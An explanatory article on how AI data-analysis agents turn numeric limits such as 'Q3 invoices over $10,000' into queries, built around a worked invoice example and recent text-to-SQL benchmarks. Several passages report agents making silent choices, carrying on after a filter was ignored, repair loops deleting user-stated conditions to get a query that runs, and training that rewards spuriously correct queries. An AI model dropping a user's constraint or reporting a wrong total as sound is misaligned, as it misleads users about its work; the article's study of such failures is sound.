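# How AI agents follow numeric limits and filters in data analysis

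## Numeric constraints in data analysis and what counts as a violation

An AI agent for data analysis is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, a database connection or a spreadsheet program. People give these agents ledgers, sales tables and survey files and ask in ordinary language for a result. The request often contains exact limits, such as only invoices above some amount, only one quarter of the year, or no more than five results. A numeric constraint is a limit that the user states as a number or a range and that determines which data count or which result is acceptable.

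An agent can break a numeric constraint and still return a number that looks ordinary. For example, a query that omits the quarter the user asked for still runs and returns a total. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on text-to-SQL (turning questions in ordinary language into SQL database queries), distinguishes syntax errors from semantic errors. The database engine catches syntax errors, such as a misspelt keyword, by itself. Queries with semantic errors run but return the wrong data, and the errors are found only when someone inspects the output or compares it with a known answer. A silent violation is a result that breaks a constraint the user stated, with no error message or warning.

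### The invoice example

Suppose a company's accounts hold seven invoices, and a user asks an agent to "total the Q3 invoices over $10,000, excluding intercompany." An intercompany invoice is one sent between companies in the same corporate group. Accountants usually leave these out of group totals so that the group does not count trade with itself.

| Invoice | Amount | Quarter | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
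| A | $9,800 | Q3 | external |
| B | $10,000 | Q3 | external |
| C | $10,400 | Q3 | external |
| D | $12,500 | Q3 | intercompany |
| E | $15,000 | Q2 | external |
| F | $18,200 | Q3 | external |
| G | $25,000 | Q3 | external |

An invoice counts only if it belongs to Q3, exceeds $10,000 and has an external customer. C, F and G qualify, and they add up to $53,600. Invoice B does not, since $10,000 is not over $10,000. In SQL the request could look like this:

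```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM invoices
WHERE quarter = 'Q3'
  AND amount > 10000
  AND customer = 'external';
```

The part after WHERE is the condition, the exact true-or-false test that the software applies to each row. This condition combines three filters, which are rules that keep some rows of a table and exclude the rest. The amount filter has a threshold of 10,000, the number at which it switches from excluding rows to keeping them.

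### How an agent works through a table

A language model alone cannot open the invoice file. It produces text, and other software, called the harness, turns that text into actions and passes the results back. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything in the agent except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model an interface for perceiving and changing its surroundings, and manage what enters and leaves the context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. It must also have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

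For the invoice request, the harness first gives the model the user's sentence, standing instructions, tool descriptions and any earlier conversation. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for sessions with many requests. At turn t, the agent receives the request u(t), the history of earlier requests, answers and analysis steps, and the working environment E(t−1), which contains any variables and tables left by earlier steps. It returns an answer y(t) and leaves a changed environment E(t). The history matters for limits because a user may have excluded intercompany items many requests ago and never repeated the instruction.

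Next the agent inspects the data by listing tables, looking up column names and reading a sample of rows. In the tests reported in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), these exploratory calls made up between 22% and 51% of an agent's work, depending on the model. Spreadsheets are harder to inspect than databases because one sheet may hold several tables, merged cells and loose notes, and a whole workbook can overflow the context window (Vuong, Tit and Cordy, *A Survey on LLMs for Spreadsheet Intelligence*). Many systems therefore detect the tables first and convert only the relevant parts to text. As a result, an agent may write a condition for rows it has never read. For example, if the sample contained no intercompany invoice, the agent has to guess how the table marks one.

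The model then writes a query, script or formula, and the harness sends it to a tool, which runs it on the full data and returns a result or an error. Difficult data usually requires more than one pass. On the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, which spreads each question's data over several databases, GPT-5.5 averaged about 16 model calls per question and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 30. At the end, the model gives the user a number in a sentence. Office software now follows the same pattern. Microsoft (2026) has made an agent in Excel generally available to most of its paying Copilot users. According to Microsoft's help page, the agent plans, works directly in the workbook, reviews the results and evaluates whether they match the user's intent. The page gives no success rate.

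Harnesses differ a lot in their controls. The one in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) runs each query on a read-only connection with a time limit and a row cap, then checks whether the query applied the period and filters that the company's definition of the metric requires. A limit that a user sets for a single question, such as $10,000, may not appear in any such definition. Many systems have fewer controls. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, surveyed 45 agents and found no explicit trust and safety mechanism in over 90% of them, though their category also includes fairness and privacy.

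### Kinds of numeric constraint

The simplest numeric constraint is a threshold on a column, such as "over $10,000". Software can check each row against it without looking at any other row. A date range works the same way, with one threshold for the start and another for the end. Some date ranges also depend on the day of the request. For example, one question in Ma and colleagues' benchmark covers "the past 6 quarters", so it must also specify which date the agent should treat as today. The intercompany exclusion contains no number, but it is also a row filter that changes the total, and an agent can omit it from a query just as it can omit a threshold.

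A threshold may also apply to groups of rows. A customer with two $6,000 invoices in Q3 meets the condition "customers whose Q3 invoices total more than $10,000", but neither invoice meets the condition "Q3 invoices over $10,000". SQL has separate clauses for the two cases. *APEX-SQL* (2026) explains in its agent's instructions that WHERE filters rows before they are added up and HAVING filters the groups afterwards.

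An agent cannot apply a limit on the number of results, such as "the five largest invoices", one row at a time, because whether an invoice belongs to the top five depends on the others. Ties also complicate these limits. *TAHOE* describes a query that ends in LIMIT 1, and so returns a single row, although the user wanted every row tied for first place.

A tolerance states how far a result may lie from a reference, for instance "the total must agree with the general ledger to within 1%". A faulty total can still meet the tolerance if the base is large enough. On a $5 million ledger, 1% is $50,000, so an error from a stray $12,500 intercompany invoice would fall within it. A budget caps what a selection or a process may use up. "Choose repairs that cost no more than $50,000 together" is a budget on the result, while the 600-second limit Ma and colleagues set for each tool call is a budget on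 the work.

All of these differ from requests in which the user gives no number and the agent supplies one. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) ran 236 analytical requests through an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. In 153 cases the query ran but did not match the request. In the largest class, 28% of the failures, the agent turned comparative words into arbitrary cutoffs, such as changing "unusually large withdrawals" to withdrawals above 10,000. That query can't violate the user's limit because the user never stated one, whereas the user in the invoice request specified $10,000, which gives a definite condition to check the query against.

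### Defining a violation

Let T be the table, and let p be the condition that the user asked for, so that p(r) is true if row r should count. Let q be the condition that the software in fact applied. The violation is the set of rows on which the two differ:

V = { r in T : p(r) ≠ q(r) }

V consists of rows that satisfy q but not p, which are wrongly included in the result, and rows that satisfy p but not q, which are wrongly left out. The invoice table shows that we can learn little about either group from a total.

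| Condition applied | Rows added up | Total | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| as requested | C, F, G | $53,600 | none |
| cutoff includes $10,000 | B, C, F, G | $63,600 | B |
| intercompany exclusion missing | C, D, F, G | $66,100 | D |
| quarter missing | C, E, F, G | $68,600 | E |
| threshold of $15,000 | F, G | $43,200 | C |

Any of the five totals would look reasonable in a report. The size of the error is also a poor guide to how serious the fault is. Leaving out the Q3 filter adds one invoice here because the table has only one from outside that quarter, but in a ledger covering several years the same mistake could make the total several times too large.

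Two standard measures for the rows an agent returns are precision, the share of those rows that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct rows that the agent returned. If the agent omits the intercompany exclusion, it returns four invoices, three of them correct, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3. If it uses a threshold of $15,000, it returns two invoices, both correct, but misses C, so precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3. Precision falls when a filter is too loose or missing, and recall falls when a filter is too tight or unnecessary.

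Text-to-SQL systems have long made both kinds of mistake. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that each model it compared produced between 7 and 61 queries that lacked a necessary WHERE clause and between 13 and 27 with a redundant one. Those models are old, and the counts show only that both mistakes are common enough to matter. A check that uses only one measure will miss one kind of mistake. Ma and colleagues, for example, grade a list by requiring every correct item and do not penalise extra ones, which amounts to testing recall. If the user had asked for a list of the qualifying invoices, the answer "C, D, F, G" would pass.

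A wrong condition can also leave V empty. Suppose the agent applies a threshold of $10,200 instead of $10,000. No invoice in the table lies between the two, so the query selects C, F and G and returns the correct total, $53,600. If an external Q3 invoice for $10,150 is later added, the correct total rises to $63,750, but the agent's query still returns $53,600. *Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (2021) calls a query spurious if it is wrong for the question but happens to produce the correct answer.

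Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) explain in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* that two queries are equivalent only if they return the same result on every possible database, so agreement on one database is weaker evidence. To measure how much weaker, they altered correct queries in one place at a time, for example by changing ">= 34" to "> 34" or by shifting a constant by one, and produced about 94 variants per query. On a single database, 5% of the variants returned the same result as the original query. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a similar case outside deliberate tests. A generated query lacked a required instruction to remove duplicates, but the grading accepted it because the test data contained no duplicates at the time.

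Conditions can look different and still be equivalent. If every amount is in whole cents, "more than 10,000" and "at least 10,000.01" keep the same rows in any table, so using either one is not a violation. "At least 10,001" is also equivalent if every amount is in whole dollars, but if amounts can include cents, it would wrongly drop an invoice for $10,000.50.

A query can return the wrong invoices and still give the correct total. Suppose it selects all external invoices from $10,000 to $20,000, regardless of quarter. It returns B, C, E and F, which add up to the correct total of $53,600 because the wrongly included B and E happen to equal the missing G. Three of the seven rows are in V, precision is 2/4, and recall is 2/3. The coincidence is contrived, but it shows why the definition compares rows and conditions, not totals.

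The definition assumes that somebody knows p. Benchmark designers write it down as a reference query, but *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that questions from real users come without a correct query. The user's question is then the only record of p.

### Four causes of a wrong total

The remedy for a total of $63,600 depends on how it arose. The query could have let in invoice B, or the agent could have selected the right invoices but typed G as 35,000 when adding them up. If the user had written "with $10,000 as the cutoff", the total might not be wrong at all.

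An ignored constraint plays no part in the computation. In the simplest case the query omits it, as with the $66,100 total, whose query had no test for intercompany items. In other cases the model includes the filter in its query, but other software discards it. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial people-search service that received a company-size range in a malformed format, dropped the range, and returned 160,884 records with a success code. Most of the records came from companies outside the range. In the test environment of *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the database tool ignored unrecognised field names, so a query meant to select some contacts returned all 415, and the agent carried on as if the filter had worked. Reading only the agent's query would not reveal the problem in either case, because the limit is there. In the definition, q is therefore the condition that took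 effect, even if the query text contains a different one.

When an agent misreads a constraint, it still applies the limit, but in altered form. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark of errors in generated queries, divides a condition into an attribute, an operator and a value, and any of the three can be wrong. A query that tests the payment date when the user meant the invoice date has the wrong attribute. The total of $63,600 comes from the wrong operator, "at least" instead of "over", and the total of $43,200 comes from the wrong value. These errors can be harder to spot than an omitted constraint because someone glancing at the query will see a filter on the right subject.

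An open choice is a point that the user's wording does not settle. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, call it a "silent choice" when a model settles such a point without telling the user. "Over $10,000" excludes $10,000 itself, but "$10,000 as the cutoff" could include it or not. "Q3" is open if a company's financial year starts in April, since its third quarter then runs from October to December. (In the invoice table the quarter column settles this.) Convention can also settle a point. Xu and colleagues dropped test questions that depended on the meaning of "between", because SQL and almost every benchmark answer include both ends. Where a choice is open, two different conditions fit the request, and a query that applies either one breaks no stated limit. The problem is that the user receives one answer without learning that there was another.

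In an arithmetic error, the agent selects the right rows (C, F and G), so V is empty, but it miscalculates the result. A common cause in databases is a join, which matches rows from two tables and can repeat a row that has several matches. If the accounts record two payments against invoice G, and the agent joins the tables without correcting for the repeated row, G is counted twice and the total comes to $78,600. Precision and recall computed on distinct invoices would still be perfect.

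Examples in *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, show how selection errors differ from calculation errors. In one task, an agent left two required data sources out of its plan and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, so all its later calculations used the wrong set of records. In another, the agent's plan was sound, but it took a simple average where the grading criteria required a weighted one.

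That second mistake counts as an error only because the criteria included the formula. Xu and colleagues use a nearly identical difference as an example of an open choice. Two films each rent for $6, one for two days and one for six, and a user asks for "the average rental price per day". Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Both calculations are right, and it is unclear from the request which one the user wants.

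## How a stated limit becomes a query or formula

The agent has to turn a limit such as "over $10,000" into a condition that software can apply. It must choose a column, a comparison, a value in the right unit and a data type, and decide whether to filter before or after the software adds up the rows. Dates and blank cells require further decisions. Users seldom specify all of this, so the agent fills in the rest from the table's documentation, the rows it has sampled or habit.

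Much of the evidence on how well models do this comes from Spider and BIRD, two public benchmarks that pair questions about databases with reference queries written by people. BIRD also supplies hints that explain how terms in the question map to the data. Both benchmarks use SQLite, a database program that stores each database in one file.

### Choosing the column, the comparison and the unit

An accounts table may have separate columns for an invoice's net amount, its amount with tax and its unpaid balance, and "over $10,000" could refer to any of them. Xu and colleagues collected 57 choices left open by BIRD and Spider questions that models had failed. In 19 of them, the largest group, it was unclear which column a phrase meant. One BIRD question asks for schools in Riverside. Filtering on the district column returns six rows, on the city column seven, and on the county column sixty. In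 *GRIPS*, Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar question about high schools in Monterey, where the system filtered by city when it should have filtered by county.

The comparison operator is easier to get right because the wording usually indicates which one is meant. "Over" and "more than" become > in a query, while "at least" becomes >=. The two operators differ only for rows exactly at the threshold, but invoices are often for round amounts, as invoice B is at $10,000.

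People also get comparisons and values wrong. For *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), SQL experts checked about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training data. One question was about "at least 200 movies", but its hint gave "> 200". Another was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query tested for more than 10. The experts corrected 52.1% of the reference queries, most often for errors unrelated to a limit's wording, such as mishandled ties, duplicates or joins. Models trained on such references can learn these mistakes. In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained on the uncorrected data removed duplicates correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it.

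A model may also replace a value it was given with a more familiar one. One BIRD hint defines "sodium-free" as sodium = 0, but the model that Zhu and colleagues were training wrote sodium < 5. US food-labelling rules set the limit at under 5 milligrams per serving, which may be where the number came from. They read 33 of this model's failures, and in 8 of them the query followed a plausible reading that the hint was meant to rule out. A company that defines "large invoice" in its own notes runs the same risk if the agent already associates "large" with a different amount.

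Units cause trouble because the column often does not show them. The condition amount > 10000 keeps every invoice over $100 if the accounts store amounts in cents, but only those over $10 million if they store thousands of dollars. A column with mixed currencies is worse, since an invoice for 50,000 yen passes the test although it is worth only a few hundred dollars. Converting it to dollars first requires an exchange rate, and the user has not said which day's rate to use.

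Percentages have the same problem. The automatic grader in *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) accepts 0.227 as equal to 22.7%. That is reasonable for a final answer, but a filter has to use the same scale as the column. Suppose a user wants invoices with a discount over 5%. If the column stores fractions, `discount > 5` returns nothing, and if it stores percentages, `discount > 0.05` returns almost every discounted invoice.

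### Amounts stored as text

Spreadsheet exports and hand-made tables often store numbers as text. A database program then compares them character by character, as it would compare words in alphabetical order. The following line asks SQLite whether each of two amounts is greater than 10000 when all of them are text:

```
SELECT '9,800' > '10000', '10,400' > '10000';
```

SQLite returns 1 (true) for the first comparison and 0 (false) for the second. In the first, the opening characters differ, and 9 comes after 1. In the second, the first two characters match, but the third is a comma in 10,400 and a zero in the limit, and SQLite sorts commas before zeros. A filter for "over $10,000" therefore includes $9,800 and excludes $10,400.

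The comma is essential to the second result. Without it, '10400' is greater than '10000' because 4 comes after 0, and only the $9,800 invoice lands on the wrong side. In the invoice example, amounts stored as text with commas would select A, F and G, which add up to $53,000 instead of $53,600. Without commas the query would select A, C, F and G, for a total of $63,400. (A sum over the raw text with commas would look absurd, because SQLite does not read "18,200" as a number above eighteen thousand. The error goes unnoticed only if the agent removes the commas for the sum and forgets them in the condition.)

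This can happen even without quotation marks around the threshold. If the table declares the column as text and the query compares it with a plain 10000, SQLite converts the number to text without warning. PostgreSQL, another database program, stops with an error instead, as does pandas, the library that most Python code uses for tables. Excel ranks any text above any number, so a formula such as =B2>10000 returns TRUE for every amount stored as text.

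Two of the benchmark failures that Xu and colleagues use as examples involve such columns. In a BIRD medical database, a protein measurement with a threshold of 30 is stored as text, so a string comparison would accept a value of 5 and reject a value of 100. In a Spider database about cars, fuel economy is also stored as text, which affects a question about the most economical model. Xu and colleagues judged that the wording of both questions calls for numeric comparison, since a high protein level means a large number. Hu and colleagues encountered the same problem when they rewrote BIRD's reference queries in Python. They had to correct 370 of the conversions by hand, mainly because of data types and formats, since SQLite converts between text and numbers automatically and Python does not.

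### Dates, blanks and the order of steps

The invoice table has a quarter column. If it had only a date column, the agent would have to write Q3 as a range, probably as dates between 2026-07-01 and 2026-09-30. SQL's BETWEEN includes both ends, but if the column also stores the time of day, "2026-09-30" means the start of that day, so the query would drop an invoice issued at 2 p.m. on 30 September. A safer condition is a date on or after 1 July and before 1 October.

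Other date limits are unclear because of the user's wording. A BIRD question asks for a client's first transaction "after opened the account", and Xu and colleagues list it as ambiguous because a transaction on the opening day could be included or excluded.

In SQL, a comparison with a blank cell is neither true nor false, so a row with a blank amount fails "over $10,000", which is usually what the user wants. But if the customer field of invoice C is blank, the condition customer <> 'intercompany' also drops C, even though nothing marks it as intercompany. The equivalent pandas condition keeps C by default. It is unclear from the user's sentence which is right, and the total depends on which tool the agent uses.

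Hu and colleagues give an example from the Riverside question, which asks for the schools with an average maths score above 400 and the type of funding each one gets. SQL keeps the group of schools whose funding type is blank, but the model's Python code dropped it because pandas leaves out blank groups by default. Some tables record missing values as zero. Zhu and colleagues corrected a reference query that computed the range of basketball players' body mass index but included players whose height or weight was unknown. The query needed the filter weight > 0 AND height > 0, which no user would think to state.

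Finally, the agent has to decide when to apply the filter. The user wants a total of invoices that are each over $10,000, so the agent must filter before it sums. If it applies the threshold to the sum instead, the software adds up all five external Q3 invoices and returns $73,400, because that total is over $10,000. The order also matters for limits on the number of results. For "the three largest Q3 invoices, excluding intercompany", the agent should remove D first and then take G, F and C. If it takes the three largest first, it gets G, F and D, removes D, and adds up only two invoices.

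Sometimes the threshold is a calculated number. One BIRD question asks for account holders with credit-card transactions below "the average, in 1998", but it is unclear which transactions to average. The order of averaging can also change a published finding. Xu and colleagues describe an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, which gave a single high-debt year in one country the same weight as a long run of such years in another. After other researchers corrected the data and gave every year equal weight, growth in high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%.

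The table applies the errors of this section one at a time to the invoice request, whose correct total is $53,600.

| Error | Rows added up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| amounts compared as text, with commas | A, F, G | $53,000 |
| amounts compared as text, without commas | A, C, F, G | $63,400 |
| amounts in cents, threshold still 10,000 | A, B, C, F, G | $73,400 |
| threshold applied to the sum | A, B, C, F, G | $73,400 |
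| G issued on the afternoon of 30 September, range ends at "2026-09-30" | C, F | $28,600 |
| customer field of C blank, SQL exclusion | F, G | $43,200 |

### Tests that change one choice at a time

A wrong answer to a benchmark question does not by itself show whether the model was unable to write the right query or interpreted the question differently. Xu and colleagues built a set of tests called SpecBridge to distinguish these two causes. Each test has three requests on the same database that differ in a single phrase. Two of the requests each state a different interpretation, and the third leaves the choice between them open.

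One of the tests uses invoices from Chinook, a sample database of a music shop. The open request is for the average of the higher-value invoices, with 3.98 "as the cutoff on the invoice total". This wording could include or exclude an invoice of exactly 3.98, and two specific requests each state one of those readings. A model that gets a specific request wrong has failed to compute that reading. If it answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one answer to the open request, it could have computed the other reading but did not report it. Raising the choice on a specific request is a false alarm, because the wording already settles whether 3.98 counts.

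A program generated the queries for each database and described each one exactly in words. Claude Opus 5.5 then proposed a choice between two readings, drawing on the choices that had caused real benchmark failures, and wrote the three requests. Code checked that the two readings gave different results on the data. After further checks by two models, 307 tests remained. Two authors reviewed these without seeing any results and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They then removed the types of choice on which benchmark references almost always agree, which left 204 tests on 12 databases. The largest groups concern the level at which to average (61 tests), whether to count rows or distinct things (47), and whether cutoffs are strict or inclusive (42). The others cover missing values, ties and one negation.

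The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By default, each model answered in one call and could see the database's structure and documentation but not its data. Xu and colleagues asked each model for a query, any important assumptions that the request did not settle, and queries for other supported readings. They scored the queries by running them, and used Opus as a model judge (a language model that grades another model's work) to score the explanations.

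The models answered 80 to 98% of the specific requests correctly but did much worse on the open requests. In tests where a model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Across all the tests, the models mentioned that there was a choice in 38 to 70%. They could compute most of the readings they left out. When asked for the missing reading alone, they computed it correctly in 72 to 94% of those tests. Each model raised at most one false alarm in 204 responses.

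Running a model several times usually fails to produce both readings. On 55 randomly chosen tests, five attempts limited to SQL produced both in at most 14 tests for any model, while a single response from Sonnet with an explanation contained both in 34. Users also can't learn which reading to expect, because the models' preference differed between sets of questions. On the SpecBridge tests about ties and counting, the models mostly took the reading that is usual in benchmark references. On BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, 90 answers matched the other reading and 37 matched the reference.

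Claude models wrote the requests and judged the answers, which could favour the two Claude models tested. Xu and colleagues repeated both steps with GPT-6 Sol and found no such advantage. The low reporting rates also do not depend on the researchers' selection. Without it, the models returned both readings even less often, in 11 to 48% of the tests they could compute.

### Results for filters and cutoffs

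Generated queries rarely contain filters, so Xu and colleagues added separate tests with one condition each. They tried date ranges, cutoffs, exclusions, pairs of categories and counts per entity. For cutoffs, they chose a value that occurs often in the column, so that including or excluding it would change the result. Of the 92 tests that passed the automatic checks, they accepted 43, all but one of which are about cutoffs. These 43 are included in the 204 above.

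| Model | Specific request right in one call (of 43) | Could compute both readings | Returned both for the open request | Named the choice (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 42 | 33 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42 | 41 | 36 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40 | 42 | 32 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 38 | 14 | 25 |

The models answered 40 to 42 of the 43 clearly worded requests correctly in one call. In the open versions, 40 of the 42 cutoff requests named a value "as the cutoff" or "threshold" with no comparison word, and the other two said "upwards of". For these requests, the models returned both the strict and the inclusive reading in 115 (72%) of the 159 cases where they could compute both, well above the rates for the full set of tests. The researchers determined whether a model could compute both by first letting it run trial queries on the database. Xu and colleagues think the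 rate is higher because a bare cutoff can be read both ways, whereas a tie or a repeated row appears only in the data or the SQL. Even Sonnet returned both readings in just one of 22 tests about ties.

Current models usually follow a clear numeric limit when it stands alone in one short request. Much of the remaining trouble with cutoffs arises when a limit has more than one reading and the model doesn't mention the others it could have computed. A user can avoid this by writing "over $10,000" or "$10,000 or more", which shows whether exactly $10,000 counts. Software can also make the model decide whether the request has more than one reading before it answers, as the Decide-Then-Answer method does.

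These results cover a narrow kind of limit. The authors dropped tests that used "between", including all 17 date-range tests. They rejected another 15 cutoff tests because words such as "passes" and "clears" already make the comparison strict. So the high scores on clear requests are no evidence of how agents handle quarters, time stamps or time zones, and very little evidence of how they handle exclusions.

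The only accepted exclusion test asked which invoice numbers have transactions "without the type 'Payment'", which could mean invoices with no payment at all or invoices with at least one transaction of another kind. All four models could compute both readings, but none returned both, and only GPT-6 Sol said that there were two. The same problem would arise with "excluding intercompany" if one invoice had both intercompany and external lines.

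### Filter errors on BIRD questions

The error analysis by Hu and colleagues is less favourable. They took the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, corrected 259 of the reference queries, and converted the databases to plain data files. Models then answered the same questions in SQL and in Python. The models included DeepSeek-R1, several sizes of Qwen, and some much smaller models. The best total scores were about 63% in both languages, with Qwen3-Max at 63.1% in SQL and 63.4% in Python.

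Errors in filter conditions were the most common type of failure, at 32.7% in SQL and 31.7% in Python. In SQL, the next most common were errors in selecting rows (21.2%), often involving LIMIT or DISTINCT, and errors in selecting columns (16.6%). Errors in the program's logic made up 17.5% of the Python failures but only 0.3% of the SQL failures, because a Python program has to spell out steps that a database carries out automatically.

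These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all answers. Qwen3-Max failed about 37% of the questions in each language. If its failures had the same mix of error types as the failures overall, filter errors would affect roughly 12% of its answers. This is an estimate because the paper does not break down error types by model. It is still higher than the 5% of clear filter requests that the four newer models got wrong in Xu and colleagues' tests.

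The newer models explain part of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. Hu and colleagues attribute many of the filter errors to vague references to time and to implied but unstated thresholds. To test the effect of wording, they allowed a model one clarifying question before it wrote any code. A second model, which had access to the reference answer, replied in ordinary language. Accuracy for Qwen3-Max rose from 63.1% to 80.1% in SQL and from 63.4% to 73.2% in Python. Most of the models' clarifying questions were about constraints and boundaries.

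A real user's reply would probably bring a smaller rise. The second model had instructions to name the columns and values in the reference, so its replies could also correct mistakes unrelated to vague wording. In one example, the model's question was which values of a status column mark a "continuation school", and the reply named a different column in another table. Even with this help, Qwen3-Max failed about a fifth of the questions in SQL.

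Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. On 100 BIRD questions they had set aside, their four models scored 49 to 74% with the original wording and 96 to 100% with an exact description of the reference query in words. This comparison also overstates the effect of ambiguity, because the description supplies every column, step and filter at once. But it shows that the models could write nearly all of these queries when told what to compute.

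Some answers that BIRD marks wrong are right under another reading of the question. Xu and colleagues checked 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings that give different answers, and accuracy rose from 25% to 57% when they accepted either answer. Those questions were mostly about ties, counting and joins, so the finding gives more reason to doubt the row-selection classes than the filter class.

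### Missing and unnecessary filters

The class of filter errors combines wrong columns, wrong values and missing filters. An audit by Mitra and colleagues separates failures by where the error first appears. They ran a simple system, which writes one query per question with a fixed prompt, on 276 BIRD questions and read all 153 failures. In 64.7% of the failures, the system had connected the question to the wrong column, value, filter or table. In another 32.0%, it had found the right data but used the wrong operation, such as a wrong comparison or time condition. The remaining 3.3% produced no usable query. These percentages do not measure how often a filter was missing, but the paper describes individual cases.

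In one case, the question was in which tournaments the table-tennis player Zhang Jike had won the most medals. MAC-SQL, an older system that divides the work among several agents, left out the filter that keeps only the tournaments with the highest count, so its query did not exclude those where he won fewer medals. In another case, the question was which user had earned a certain badge first. The generated query joined the tables correctly but returned every user tied for first place, while the reference answer was a single name.

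The second case is less clearly an error. The word "user" is singular, which supports a single result, but several people earned the badge at the same time. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, treat it as a mistake when a query returns only one of several rows tied for the highest value, and they rewrote BIRD's references to include all the tied rows. The same result can therefore have too many rows by one audit's standard and be correct by the other's.

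Training can also reward a missing filter. A common method gives a model credit whenever its query returns the same result as the reference query on a sample database, which a wrong query can do by coincidence. Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happened while they trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open model. They used a program that looks for a small database on which two queries would give different results. On average, 32.8% of the queries that had earned credit were not equivalent to the reference, and the share did not fall as training went on. They list a missing condition among the errors that can go undetected, but do not count it separately.

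Models also add unnecessary filters. Hu and colleagues report a question that asked for the active district with the highest average reading score. The model took "district" to mean that it should keep only rows marked as district records, and it named the Santa Cruz County Office, with a score of 638. The reference solution used all rows and named Palo Alto Unified, with 642. The user never asked for the added filter, but it may be a defensible reading, since Xu and colleagues list the same question as open.

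Mitra and colleagues describe a question about a medal table in which the user asked how many "International medals" an athlete had won in 2019. The model searched for the word "International" in the names of tournaments and places, found no match, and returned 0 instead of 1. If the user had asked for a list, the same filter would have produced an empty table.

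## How repairing an empty or failed query can remove a filter

When an agent's query fails or returns no rows, the harness passes the error message or empty result back to the model, which rewrites the query and runs it again. This repair loop corrects many mistakes, but a model can also end the loop by weakening or deleting a condition the user stated.

*SafeQL* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes the usual repair loop. After each failure, the harness adds the failed query and its error to the prompt, and the model generates a whole new query. The loop stops at the first query that runs without an error, and it never checks whether the new query's condition matches the one the user asked for.

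Suppose the invoice table has a date column but no quarter column, and the agent filters on `quarter = 'Q3'`. The database returns a missing-column error. The model can replace the condition with a date range, which gives the correct total of $53,600, or delete it, which gives $68,600. Both queries run, so either one ends the repair loop. Because the model rewrites the whole query, it can also change conditions unrelated to the error, such as the $10,000 threshold.

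### Why an empty result is ambiguous

A database does not raise an error when a query returns an empty result. Lee and Kim count empty results as errors, following many text-to-SQL benchmarks, but they note that empty results "may not always correspond to incorrect queries".

Suppose the user asks for Q3 2026 and the agent writes `quarter = 'Q3 2026'`, but the invoice data uses the label "FY26-Q3". No row matches. The agent would get the same empty result if it had mistyped the label, or if the company had sent no invoices that quarter. "None" is the right answer only in the last case. To tell which case applies, the agent has to run another query, such as one that lists the labels in the quarter column. The table shows how several possible repairs would change the total.

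| Repair | Rows added up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| translate the label to "FY26-Q3" | C, F, G | $53,600 |
| accept any label that contains "Q3" | C, F, G | $53,600 |
| use the other stored label, "FY26-Q2" | E | $15,000 |
| drop the quarter filter | C, E, F, G | $68,600 |
| drop all the filters | A to G | $100,900 |

All five repairs return a number, so a loop that only checks for a result would accept any of them. The second is right only because the table covers a single year. If the ledger also had invoices labelled "FY25-Q3", the query would include them. Even the first repair assumes that the user means the company's financial quarter. If the user means a calendar quarter, the right label could be "FY26-Q2".

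In SQL, a sum over no rows returns one row containing NULL, and in pandas it returns 0. A harness that starts a repair only when a query returns zero rows would therefore miss the failed invoice query, and the agent might report that Q3 invoices totaled zero.

### MCI-SQL

In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model repair the query as it writes it. The model first drafts a query and decides whether it fits the question. If it does, the model polishes the draft; otherwise, it splits the question into parts, writes and tests a query for each, and then combines them. After every run, the harness sends one of four instructions, depending on whether the query returned ordinary rows, blank values, nothing at all, or an error. The model has at most six rounds.

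Wang and colleagues treat an empty list or a count of zero as a sign that the filters are too strict or the joins are wrong. Their instruction for this case lists three possible causes: the query writes a value in a different format from the database, the value itself doesn't match, or the query joins or compares unrelated columns. In one of their examples, the query gives a school number as 40, but the database stores it as 0040. For mismatched text, the model should first search loosely for similar values, then filter strictly on the one that fits. In the invoice example, a loose search for "Q3" would find "FY26-Q3", and the strict filter would then exclude other years.

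The instruction doesn't cover the case where no rows match. In the invoice table, the correct answer to "How many external invoices are over $50,000?" is 0, but that count would trigger a correction in MCI-SQL.

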